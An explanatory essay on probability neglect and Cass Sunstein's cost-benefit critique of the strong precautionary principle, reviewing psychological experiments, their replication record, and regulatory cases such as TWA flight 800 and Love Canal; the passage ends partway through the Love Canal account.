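# Probability neglect and the cost-benefit critique of worst-case precaution

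## What is the dispute over worst cases and precaution?

Probability neglect means responding to how bad an outcome is while giving too little weight to how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named it in 2002 and has since made it part of a wider critique of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which governments act against a possible harm before scientists have established it. Sunstein argues that regulators should normally weigh a measure's costs and benefits, taking probabilities into account, and should plan around the worst case only in special conditions. Many environmentalists reply that cost-benefit analysis has allowed harmful products onto the market. Most of the early examples came from pollution, nuclear power and genetically modified food. The dispute now extends to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some people think could cause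 human extinction, though nobody can state the probability.

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) starts with a community near an abandoned hazardous waste site. Deaths and illnesses there seem unusually common, and many residents suspect the site. Officials say it is extremely unlikely to cause harm, but the residents distrust them. The government can act on the worst case, that the site may be killing people, and clean it up or move the families out however small the chance. Or it can weigh the worst case by its probability and spend only what the small reduction in risk is worth.

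Residents who distrust the officials may be disputing the probability rather than ignoring it. The official estimate may be wrong, and a cluster of illnesses is some evidence that it is. Another of Sunstein's examples avoids this ambiguity. After an aeroplane crash that many people attribute to terrorism, some travellers agree that the statistical risk of flying is exceedingly small but still refuse to fly, partly to spare themselves the anxiety.

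### Putting a value on a small risk

Weighing a worst case by its probability means working out an expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), offers a choice between two losses:

- a sure loss of $20: 1 × −$20 = −$20.00
- a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980: (0.01 × −$1,980) + (0.99 × $0) = −$19.80

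The gamble is slightly better, yet most people would take the sure loss. People who buy insurance make the same kind of choice, which economists call risk aversion. An example in Sunstein's earlier essay shows how this differs from probability neglect. Someone might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but a very cautious person could still want the deal. Suppose the same person would also pay $100 when the risk is 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss is less than a cent. That would be probability neglect, because the person would pay the same amount even though the loss is a hundred times less likely.

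Cost-benefit analysis applies expected value to public policy by comparing a policy's expected gains and losses, usually in money, with those of the alternatives. When lives are at stake, the analyst needs a price for small risks of death. Economists derive one from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to remove or reduce a risk. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an explanatory page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives a standard example in which 100,000 people each say what they would pay to cut their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a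 Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated in 2026) puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

That number can be used to estimate what removing the hazard at the waste site is worth. Suppose 5,000 people live nearby and the site adds 1 in 100,000 to each person's yearly chance of dying. That is 0.05 expected deaths a year, so removing the hazard is worth about $710,000 a year. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, there are five expected deaths a year, and removing the hazard is worth about $71 million a year. The worst case for any one resident, death from the contamination, is the same in both calculations.

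Officials who do these calculations know they are rough. EPA guidelines (2024) use the example of a suburban hazardous waste site, where analysts would ideally base the figure on exposed residents' preferences about the particular cancer risk they face. Time and money seldom permit that, so analysts borrow existing estimates. A policy passes the cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The test omits the distribution of gains and losses, which matters a great deal to people who live beside a dump that served a whole region. The EPA acknowledges this omission and accepts that policy-makers need other information too.

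American governments have used cost-benefit analysis for decades, though mostly by presidential order. The Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, and the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act prohibit it. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. The present administration has moved away from that. The White House (2025) ordered the budget office to withdraw its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis and bring back the 2003 version. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi report in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that agencies now have instructions to repeal rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to benefits and costs. In practice, then, cost-benefit analysis has rivals other than precaution.

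### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The arithmetic above requires a probability, and sometimes none is available. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), Sunstein traces the distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who each drew it independently in 1921. Keynes was referring to matters on which "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Later writers have drawn finer distinctions, and the waste site can illustrate each case.

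If toxicologists can say that the site adds 1 in 100,000 to a resident's yearly chance of dying, the government faces a risk, meaning that it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If they can say only that the increase is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, it faces bounded uncertainty. Under Knightian uncertainty, the toxicologists can list what the chemicals might do, from nothing to cancers and birth defects, but cannot attach a probability to any of these outcomes. If the drums hold a mixture that nobody has studied, and the toxicologists cannot even list the possible harms, the government is in ignorance.

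There is no sharp line between these conditions. A range from 1.99 to 2 per cent is almost a risk, while a range from 1 to 99 per cent gives a regulator almost no information. Regulators can often still compare costs and benefits under bounded uncertainty. Removing the hazard is worth $710,000 a year at the low end of the toxicologists' range and $71 million a year at the high end. A clean-up that costs $500,000 a year is worthwhile at either end, so the government need not know where in the range the true value lies. A clean-up that costs $10 million a year is worthwhile only at the high end, so the decision depends on where the true value lies.

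People who focus on the worst case under Knightian uncertainty, when they cannot assign probabilities to outcomes, are not neglecting probability. Sunstein conceded this in a footnote to his 2002 essay, writing that people in this position "might do well to focus on the worst case", and so follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Much of the later argument about climate change and AI depends on whether regulators can assign probabilities.

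### Weak and strong wordings of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has no single definition. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein counts at least twenty, not all of them compatible, and arranges them on a continuum from weak to strong. Three texts come up repeatedly.

The earliest is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). Its principle 11(b) says that proponents of activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature" must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Sunstein quotes that last clause, which is very strong taken alone, since almost no one fully understands the effects of anything new. The rest of the sentence softens it a little by limiting the rule to significant risks and requiring a comparison of benefits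 with damage that an economist would recognise.

Ten years later, governments agreed on something weaker. Under Principle 15 of the UN Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason "for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle does not specify how much governments should do. Quotations and paraphrases often drop the word "cost-effective", but it matters because it lets governments consider costs while following the principle. It does not require a full cost-benefit test, since a measure can reach a goal cheaply and still cost more than the goal is worth.

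The third text came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the result as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causal links lack full scientific proof. They dropped Rio's condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and they did not mention cost. They also shifted the "burden of proof" from the public to whoever proposes the activity. They objected that the existing methods, risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave the victims to prove the damage afterwards. They wanted decision-makers to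 examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action", a requirement that critics of the statement seldom quote.

Sunstein remarks that the strength of the Wingspread statement depends on what the proponent has to prove. SEHN's own explanation sets a demanding standard, requiring those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness". Other advocates have gone at least as far. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2002, Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, described a principle that stops a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

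The weak precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. The Rio text is the model. The strong precautionary principle requires that an activity that might cause serious harm be restricted until someone shows it to be safe. The charter's final clause and the Blackwelder version are strong versions, and so is Wingspread if "burden of proof" means the burden of proving harmlessness. Other rules fall between the two. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein borrows, distinguishes four rules. The weakest only prevents uncertainty from blocking regulation. The other three require, respectively, a margin of safety, the best available technology, and outright prohibition unless the proponent can show that there is no appreciable risk.

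Sunstein accepts the weak principle. He considers it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no costly steps should be taken on global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem. His 2003 article criticizes a strong version, which requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment once the claim passes a minimal test of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein believes that many of the principle's keenest supporters understand it this way. However, this definition is stricter than the wording of the Wingspread statement, which affects how much the critique refutes.

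### Three separate claims

Sunstein's case against worst-case precaution contains a claim about psychology, a claim about logic and a claim about policy.

In the 2002 essay, Sunstein makes the psychological claim that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people focus on the bad outcome and give its likelihood too little weight. He supports this with experiments on electric shocks and arsenic, and with the public response to waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax. He argues that once emotions are engaged, large differences in probability move people far less than standard theory predicts. He does not argue, as critics sometimes suppose, that most people are indifferent to those differences most of the time. Probability neglect may also produce too little alarm, as when people treat a substantial lifetime risk as if it did not exist.

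Sunstein's central claim in the 2003 article is that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, and the principle therefore forbids them all. This argument is logical and does not depend on people's emotions. Sunstein uses psychology only to explain why so many people find the principle helpful, arguing that they see some of the risks and overlook the others. Probability neglect is one of his five explanations, along with loss aversion, a belief that nature is benevolent, the ease with which some dangers come to mind, and inattention to the side effects of regulation.

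The policy claim, about what to do instead, has changed the most over the years. In 2003 Sunstein declined to offer a replacement for the precautionary principle. *Laws of Fear* (2005) proposed close attention to costs and benefits, together with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gave the narrower rule the name in its title. It defended the rule partly on the ground that people sometimes underrate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) treated panic and utter neglect as opposite mistakes, and asked what people lose from precautions as well as from inaction. The emphasis had shifted further by the time of the pandemic, and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) argued that maximin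 may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough. The 2024 essay extends this to AI, arguing that strong protective measures are reasonable where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. It also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains.

Any of these claims could be wrong without the others being wrong. If the experiments on emotion and probability were weak, a rule that forbids every option would still be useless. If defenders of precaution repaired the rule, say by limiting it to sufficiently serious harms and requiring a comparison of alternatives, frightened people might still neglect probabilities. Someone could also accept both of Sunstein's points but deny that cost-benefit analysis should decide what happens to the families beside the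 waste site, because the test takes no account of who bears the risk.

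## Do vivid worst cases make people ignore probability?

Sunstein's psychological claim combines two findings that need separate evidence. The first is that people barely distinguish one small probability from another, even when the danger doesn't frighten them. Researchers have documented this many times. The second is that strong emotion seems to make people even less sensitive to probability, so that even the gap between a remote chance and a near certainty makes little difference to them. The argument about vivid worst cases depends on this second finding, which rests on fewer and smaller experiments. One of the best known failed to replicate when a much larger team repeated it.

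### Small probabilities look alike

Someone who would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk should pay about $1 to remove a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of the same harm. Sums this small hardly affect a person's budget, so economists expect willingness to pay to be almost proportional to the risk removed. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) found no such proportionality in experiments on accidents at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, people would pay the same average amount for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Payments were also much the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

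Each participant saw only one risk, so nobody judged a 1 in 100,000 risk to be no worse than one a hundred times smaller. Most people know which of those is worse, but a figure such as 1 in 100,000 means little with nothing to compare it to, a problem psychologists call evaluability. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, including comparisons with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, placed along the probability scale. Their participants may have been unable, rather than unwilling, to use the number.

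Showing people several risks together helps them take account of probability less than one might expect. In a 1985 British safety survey, the economist Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same amount even when the probability of harm changed a great deal. Ten years later, Jones-Lee's team asked about serious road injuries. Respondents would pay only 20 per cent more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries.

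That result is also a problem for cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a respondent would pay $100 for the smaller cut and therefore $120 for the larger. The implied value of preventing one injury is then $2.5 million for the smaller cut but $1 million for the larger. An analyst who uses such a survey will get a different value for the same injury depending on the size of the risk reduction in the question.

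Sunstein lists several more surveys with the same pattern. The amount people would pay hardly changed with the probability of illness from eating oysters, or with the amount of risk from pesticide residues on fresh produce. In a survey about hazardous waste, people offered less money as the stated reduction in their risk of death grew. Other researchers found that many people do not look for probabilities at all. Shoppers explaining why they would buy a warranty did not mention the chance that the product would break, and people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for data on probabilities.

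Insensitivity to probability can also produce too little caution. When researchers offered people insurance against unlikely losses, the responses fell into two groups: below some threshold, people treated the risk as zero and would pay little or nothing, and above it they would pay far more than the expected loss. In another study, 90 per cent of people told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 1 in 4 million per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. One person on one trip may reasonably round so small a chance down to zero, but a government cannot, because a 1 in 500,000 risk to each of 200 million people means 400 expected cases.

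Mankaï, Marchand and Le (2024), in the meta-analysis *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks*, pooled 38 studies and found that people would pay an average of 87 per cent of their expected losses for insurance. A risk-averse person should pay more than 100 per cent, so the usual mistake in these studies is to buy too little protection. People would pay more relative to the expected loss when the probability was very small, as one would expect if they fail to scale their payments down as the risk shrinks.

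Participants also offered more, relative to the expected loss, in studies that told them the probability. So they did not ignore the probability altogether, but learning how small it was did not reassure them. However, the studies also differed in many other ways. Mankaï and colleagues also excluded risks to health and life, where emotion is likely to be strongest.

### Shocks, fines and arsenic

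The central experiment on the effect of emotion comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some, the bad outcome was a $20 penalty. For others, it was an affect-rich outcome (one that arouses strong emotion), a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 when its chance was 1 per cent to $18 when it was 99 per cent, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

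Sunstein treats this as the clearest confirmation of probability neglect. Rottenstreich and Hsee drew a more limited conclusion, which they framed in terms of prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In this theory, people convert probabilities into weights that are too high for small chances and too low for large ones, so the weights change steeply near 0 and 100 per cent and slowly in between. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that emotion exaggerates this pattern. Someone facing a shock would be very sensitive to whether it is impossible, merely possible or certain, but rather insensitive to differences in probability between those extremes.

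A third figure from their shock study supports that reading. The median payment when the shock was certain was $19.86, according to a footnote in Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% therefore added $3 to the median payment, while raising it from 99% to 100% added nearly $10. People who ignored probability would have paid about the same at all three levels. The participants seem to have distinguished a possible shock from a certain one, but to have given little weight to how likely a possible shock was.

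Sunstein then ran an experiment closer to a real regulatory decision, the EPA's pending choice of how much arsenic to allow in drinking water. The risks were roughly the size that the agency was considering. Sunstein randomly assigned 83 University of Chicago law students to four groups and asked for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. At each risk level, one group read only that the risk was of cancer, and the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Everyone chose among $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, and $800 or more.

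| Cancer risk eliminated | Plain description, mean (median) | Vivid description, mean (median) | Both descriptions, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) | $103.57 ($50) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | $220.73 ($100) |
| Both risks | $129.61 ($50) | $188.33 ($100) | $161.45 ($100) |

Sunstein predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter much less to students who had read the vivid description. The mean payment rose by 173 per cent with the plain description and by 81 per cent with the vivid one. The difference between these increases was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, and the claim about emotion depends on it. Sunstein still calls the result "highly suggestive" because it agrees with other findings.

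The dollar amounts support the hypothesis less than the percentages do. The larger risk added $123 to the mean payment in the plain groups and $108 in the vivid groups, almost the same amount. The percentages differ mainly because students who read the vivid description already offered more for the smaller risk. The medians fit the hypothesis better, since the vivid groups' median stayed at $100, but Sunstein warns against relying on them because the list offered only two answers between $25 and $200.

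The vivid wording raised the overall mean from $129.61 to $188.33, but this increase was not significant either. Only probability had a clearly significant effect. Across all the students, a risk ten times larger roughly doubled the mean payment. The Chicago experiment therefore confirms that people respond too weakly to changes in small probabilities, but leaves open whether emotion makes their response even weaker. The word "cancer" may have blurred the comparison by also frightening the students who read the plain wording.

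A repeat with 67 Harvard law students produced a stronger result. In the plain groups, Zeckhauser and Sunstein found that the mean payment rose from $59.21 for the smaller risk to $241.25 for the larger. In the vivid groups, the mean rose from $211.67 to $250, while the median fell from $200 to $100. They report that the difference between the two increases was highly significant. In one sentence they attribute the significant increase to the emotional description, but their table shows that it belongs to the unemotional one. The result supports the hypothesis, but the groups had between 13 and 20 students each, and Sunstein's earlier experiment had not found a significant difference with a larger sample.

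Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked 70 students in the same Harvard class how much they would demand to accept a real electric shock, either with certainty or with a 1 per cent chance, and either that day or a year later. Anyone who asked for less than a figure set by the experimenters would accept the shock, or the chance of one, and be paid that figure, so the students had no reason to exaggerate. The median demand was $50 in three of the four groups and $100 in the group offered a certain shock a year later. Means were higher when the shock was certain, but a few extreme answers drove them up and the differences were not significant.

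This looks like a stark case of neglect, since a hundredfold difference in probability left the median unchanged for a shock that day and only doubled it for a shock a year later. But certainty made no difference in the same-day groups, which conflicts with the 2001 study, where it raised the payment a great deal. Medians of $50 and $100 may also mean that many students named a round sum that seemed a decent fee. No group priced a chance of losing cash, so the experiment cannot show that emotion was responsible. Zeckhauser and Sunstein had expected a year of waiting to raise the price by adding anxiety, but the price did not rise.

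### Outrage and worry

Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, and his colleagues studied a different emotion, outrage. They described risks that tend to provoke it, such as radiation from nuclear waste, and risks that do not, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground. Sunstein reports that people who read about nuclear waste reacted no more strongly when the risk was 1 in 100,000 than when it was ten times smaller. When the risks were equal, those who read about nuclear waste felt much more threatened than those who read about radon and were much readier to act. Outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Explaining the figures by comparison with normal levels of risk reduced the effect, but only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference.

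Zeckhauser and Sunstein raise another possible explanation for these results. Radon comes out of the ground, whereas a company or an agency puts nuclear waste near people's homes. People may want compensation for the imposition as well as for the danger, and the amount they want for the imposition need not depend much on the probability of harm. Someone who objects to a neighbour's dumping could object just as strongly after a tenfold cut in the chance of illness without making a mistake about risk. The studies show that outrage changes how people respond to a risk, but not that it makes them ignore the probability of harm.

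Probability can also affect people's decisions while barely affecting their emotions. In laboratory studies that Sunstein cites, people waited through a countdown for a painful shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a more intense shock, but the probability of receiving it made no difference. In another experiment, people priced risky investments. Their prices properly reflected the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry hardly did. A person can therefore feel as anxious about a remote danger as about a likely one and still decide sensibly, so evidence about anxiety alone cannot establish that people choose badly.

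### The replication record

The theory covers hope as well as fear. Lottery players seem to dwell on the prize rather than the odds. Rottenstreich and Hsee tested how people respond to hopeful prospects by asking 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. The share choosing the kiss was 35 per cent when the prize was certain and 70 per cent when each prize had only a 1 per cent chance. The researchers inferred that the emotional prize kept more of its attraction than the money did as the probability fell.

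Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this choice with 7,218 participants in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which laboratories in many countries reran well-known psychology experiments. Of the participants offered a 1 per cent chance of getting what they chose, 47 per cent chose the kiss, compared with 51 per cent of those offered it for certain. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and in the opposite direction to the prediction. The effect was −0.08 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03), compared with 0.74 in the original study.

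The replication's sample was about 180 times the size of the original, so it is strong evidence that the kiss result was a fluke, or at least that it does not hold in general. It also weakens the broader theory, because Rottenstreich and Hsee derived their predictions about kisses and shocks from the same idea about emotion and probability. It does not refute the shock result, which concerned pain rather than pleasure and payments rather than choices between prizes. It also does not affect the surveys on small probabilities, which do not depend on emotion.

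Nobody seems to have tried to replicate the shock study in the same way. FORRT, an open-research group, runs an online atlas of replications, and its page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists only the failed replication of the kiss study. The atlas also covers *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, a 2004 paper in which Hsee and Rottenstreich argued that emotion makes people insensitive to amounts as well as to probabilities. Feldman and Tam replicated that paper in 2021 with mixed results. They again found that the monetary value of a gift of music books mattered less to people than the value of a gift of cash. The effect was small in the original and about half that size in the replication. The best-known demonstration about fear still rests on a single study from 2001 and a partial imitation at Harvard.

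### Skipping probabilities or distorting them

A separate line of research examines how people make emotional choices. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a drug, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between two drugs at a time, such as one with a 15 per cent chance of fever and another with a 10 per cent chance of insomnia. They also faced the same choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the amount they had said they would pay to avoid it. A student who would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever, for example, would now see a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 francs.

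Students who weighed side effects as they weighed money would have made the same choices both times, but on average they switched in 46 per cent of the problems. They picked the option with the better expected value 61 per cent of the time when money was at stake and 49 per cent of the time when side effects were. Pachur and colleagues found that expected value best matched the choices of 60 per cent of the students for money and 30 per cent for side effects. Maximin, which ignores probabilities, best matched 5 per cent for money and 45 per cent for side effects. (Psychologists often call this rule minimax when the outcomes are losses.) There was a similar but smaller shift towards ignoring probabilities in a second study, with 80 students and pleasant outcomes such as a sea view or a massage.

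In a third study, the researchers hid the probabilities and outcomes behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones 96 students clicked open. In the money problems, the students looked up probabilities and outcomes about equally often, roughly 5.5 times each per choice. In the drug problems, they looked up outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. Maximin now fitted 76 per cent of the students in the drug problems, but probably fewer followed it strictly. Anyone who did would have no use for the probabilities, and most students evidently did consult them, though less often when the outcomes were emotional.

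The classification also offered only two rules, so it could have classified students as using maximin when they used probabilities but distorted them badly. When Pachur and colleagues compared maximin with prospect theory across all the choices in the drug problems, neither fitted clearly better.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, set out to settle this with 82 students and 44 problems of each kind, enough to fit prospect theory to each person. They used a standard formula for the weight w(p) that a person gives to a stated probability p:

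w(p) = δp^γ ÷ [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

The parameter γ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in probability, and δ raises or lowers all the weights together. If both equal 1, the weight is simply the probability. For losses of money, the average estimates were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72, which give a weight of 0.15 to a 1 per cent chance and 0.94 to a 99 per cent chance. For side effects, the averages were γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58, which give weights of 0.54 and 0.96. A 99 per cent chance of a side effect therefore gets less than twice the weight of a 1 per cent chance. Distortion this severe is hard to distinguish from neglect, and for many practical purposes the difference doesn't matter.

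When the two accounts were fitted to individual students, prospect theory best described 95 per cent of them in the money problems and maximin none. In the drug problems, maximin best described 31 per cent and prospect theory 29 per cent, while neither did better than guessing for the remaining 40 per cent. Suter and colleagues conclude that emotional outcomes lead some people, but not everybody, to use a simple rule that ignores probabilities. The size of the unclassified group is a reason for caution, since nobody yet knows how those students were deciding.

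The psychologists McGraw, Shafir and Todorov had suggested another explanation, that people find it hard to multiply a probability by something that is not a number, such as a fever, and that emotion might play no part. To test this, Suter and colleagues showed half the students each side effect together with the sum they had named for avoiding it. This made no detectable difference to how often they chose the option with the better expected value. The researchers also found that people were less sensitive to probability when outcomes were more upsetting, even among the money problems alone. However, the more upsetting losses were also much bigger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so the size of the loss may explain part of that result.

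Frank and Pachur (2023), in *Medical Versus Financial Risky Decision Making in Older and Younger Adults*, again found the basic gap between medical and financial choices. They registered their plan in advance and tested 100 people aged 65 to 80 and 100 aged 18 to 29. Both age groups were more averse to risk, and made worse decisions, when side effects were at stake than when money was. This is better evidence than the shock study that emotional outcomes change how people use probabilities. But none of the participants in these experiments faced a catastrophe, since they were choosing between two ordinary hazards with known chances.

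### Availability and the certainty effect

Two other well-known biases produce behaviour that looks like probability neglect. One is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just watched news of a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying and take the train. That person is acting on a probability, though a mistaken one, so better statistics might change their mind. They would not change the minds of the travellers in the previous section, who already agree that the risk is exceedingly small and still refuse to fly.

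Outside the laboratory, probability neglect is hard to distinguish from availability, as Sunstein admits. In one experiment, people would pay more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for insurance against all causes, although the wider policy also covers terrorism. Sunstein thinks the word calls up images that crowd out probability, but it may equally make a deadly attack seem more likely, which would be availability. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting estimates of a danger, one from industry and one from government, and found that they leaned towards the more alarming estimate whichever side it came from. Sunstein partly attributes this to a focus on the worst case, but the finding concerns which probability people believe. Experiments that state the probability, as the arsenic and shock studies did, make the two explanations easier to separate, provided participants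 accept the number.

The other bias is the certainty effect. People will pay much more to cut a risk from 1 per cent to zero than from 4 per cent to 3, although each cut prevents the same amount of harm. Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeat an illustration from Kahneman and Tversky, in which a person forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed from the gun. Most people would pay substantially more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. They are not ignoring probability, since they are highly sensitive to the change that eliminates the risk.

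Sunstein treats the two effects as connected because both can arise when people sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and neglect the degrees in between. Each effect can also distort measurements of the other. All four arsenic groups said how much they would pay to eliminate a risk completely, so every answer may include a premium for reaching zero. If that premium is the same whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, people will look less sensitive to probability than they would be if the risk were only reduced.

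### Stated payments and real ones

In most of these studies, participants did not pay anything. A student who ticks $100 for cleaner water may be expressing strong disapproval of cancer rather than stating what they would pay. Because that disapproval does not depend on the size of the risk, the answer need not depend on it either. Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence comes largely from surveys, and that people might consider probability more when making real choices.

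People seem to neglect probability even when real money is at stake. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, ran an insurance experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss. Many participants would pay nothing, and many others would pay large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, worry predicted what people would pay much better than their own probability estimates did, and raising the probability a thousandfold had almost no effect. The ambiguity gave participants some reason not to rely on the probability, but a thousandfold increase is a large difference to ignore. The meta-analysis by Mankaï and colleagues similarly found no robust difference between studies that gave people a financial incentive to answer truthfully and studies that did not.

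Some market evidence suggests that people do respond to probability. Studies reviewed by Viscusi show that workers in riskier jobs earn a premium, and that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious injury. Sunstein also cites an unpublished study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce the small risk of an air disaster, presumably because they face the precautions on every trip. Prices can reflect risk even if only some buyers understand the odds, because those buyers avoid overpriced or dangerous products, which changes the price for everyone. A citizen who demands protection from a remote danger usually pays only a small part of the cost, and so has less reason to check the odds than a traveller who has to wait in the security queue.

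## How does probability neglect reach the law, and is it always a mistake?

People who neglect probability in private mostly hurt themselves, by worrying or by choosing a slower and more dangerous way to travel. Once they ask the government for protection, everyone pays for it. Sunstein and his co-authors describe how this happens in four steps. First, a vivid event makes a danger easy to remember. Second, people demand action because the harm would be terrible, without asking how likely it is. Third, officials win credit for acting and expect blame if they urge patience. Fourth, they adopt a rule whose cost bears little relation to the size of the risk.

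Patt and Zeckhauser (2001), in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, argue that events, rather than sound science, push environmental problems onto the political agenda. Governments signed an ambitious ozone treaty only after scientists identified a "hole" over Antarctica, which people could picture more easily than a fall in the concentration of a gas. Climate change drew national attention in the United States in the hot summer of 1988, when much of Yellowstone National Park burned, although Europe had an unusually cold summer that year. Both problems were real, so a vivid event can lead governments to address a problem that deserves attention, even if the event itself is a poor reason to do so.

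Officials' readiness to act is an example of what Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, call action bias, a liking for action that people carry over into situations where the usual reasons for acting do not apply. In their surveys about hypothetical decisions to help one of two sites, respondents preferred improving one site to preventing the other from getting worse, even though the choice of which site to describe as improved was arbitrary. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, connect this bias with probability neglect and add that action bias is especially likely when people can get credit for responding to a risk. That is plausible, but the surveys did not test it, because they measured the preferences of individuals who had no voters to please.

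The response to the crash of TWA flight 800, which killed 230 people in 1996, fits the pattern. Kuran and Sunstein (2007, first published 1999) report in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that a White House commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism 45 days after it was created. President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month, although officials apparently did not believe that terrorists had caused the crash. The measures cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. They may also have caused deaths, because extra delay and expense lead some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. Zeckhauser and Sunstein make the same argument about airport security after September 2001. Both arguments are based on the relative safety of planes and cars rather than a count of deaths, and the result depends on how many travellers switch to driving.

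### Love Canal

The waste site in Sunstein's opening example resembles Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there. It then covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were then built. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and newspapers began to report that residents feared for their health.

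In early 1978 the EPA confirmed that basements near the dump contained low levels of carcinogens, but judged that they posed no threat. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organising protests. The local health department cited studies that had found no evidence of leukaemia, but it did not explain what its figures meant, and the figures reassured nobody. That August the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. Other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

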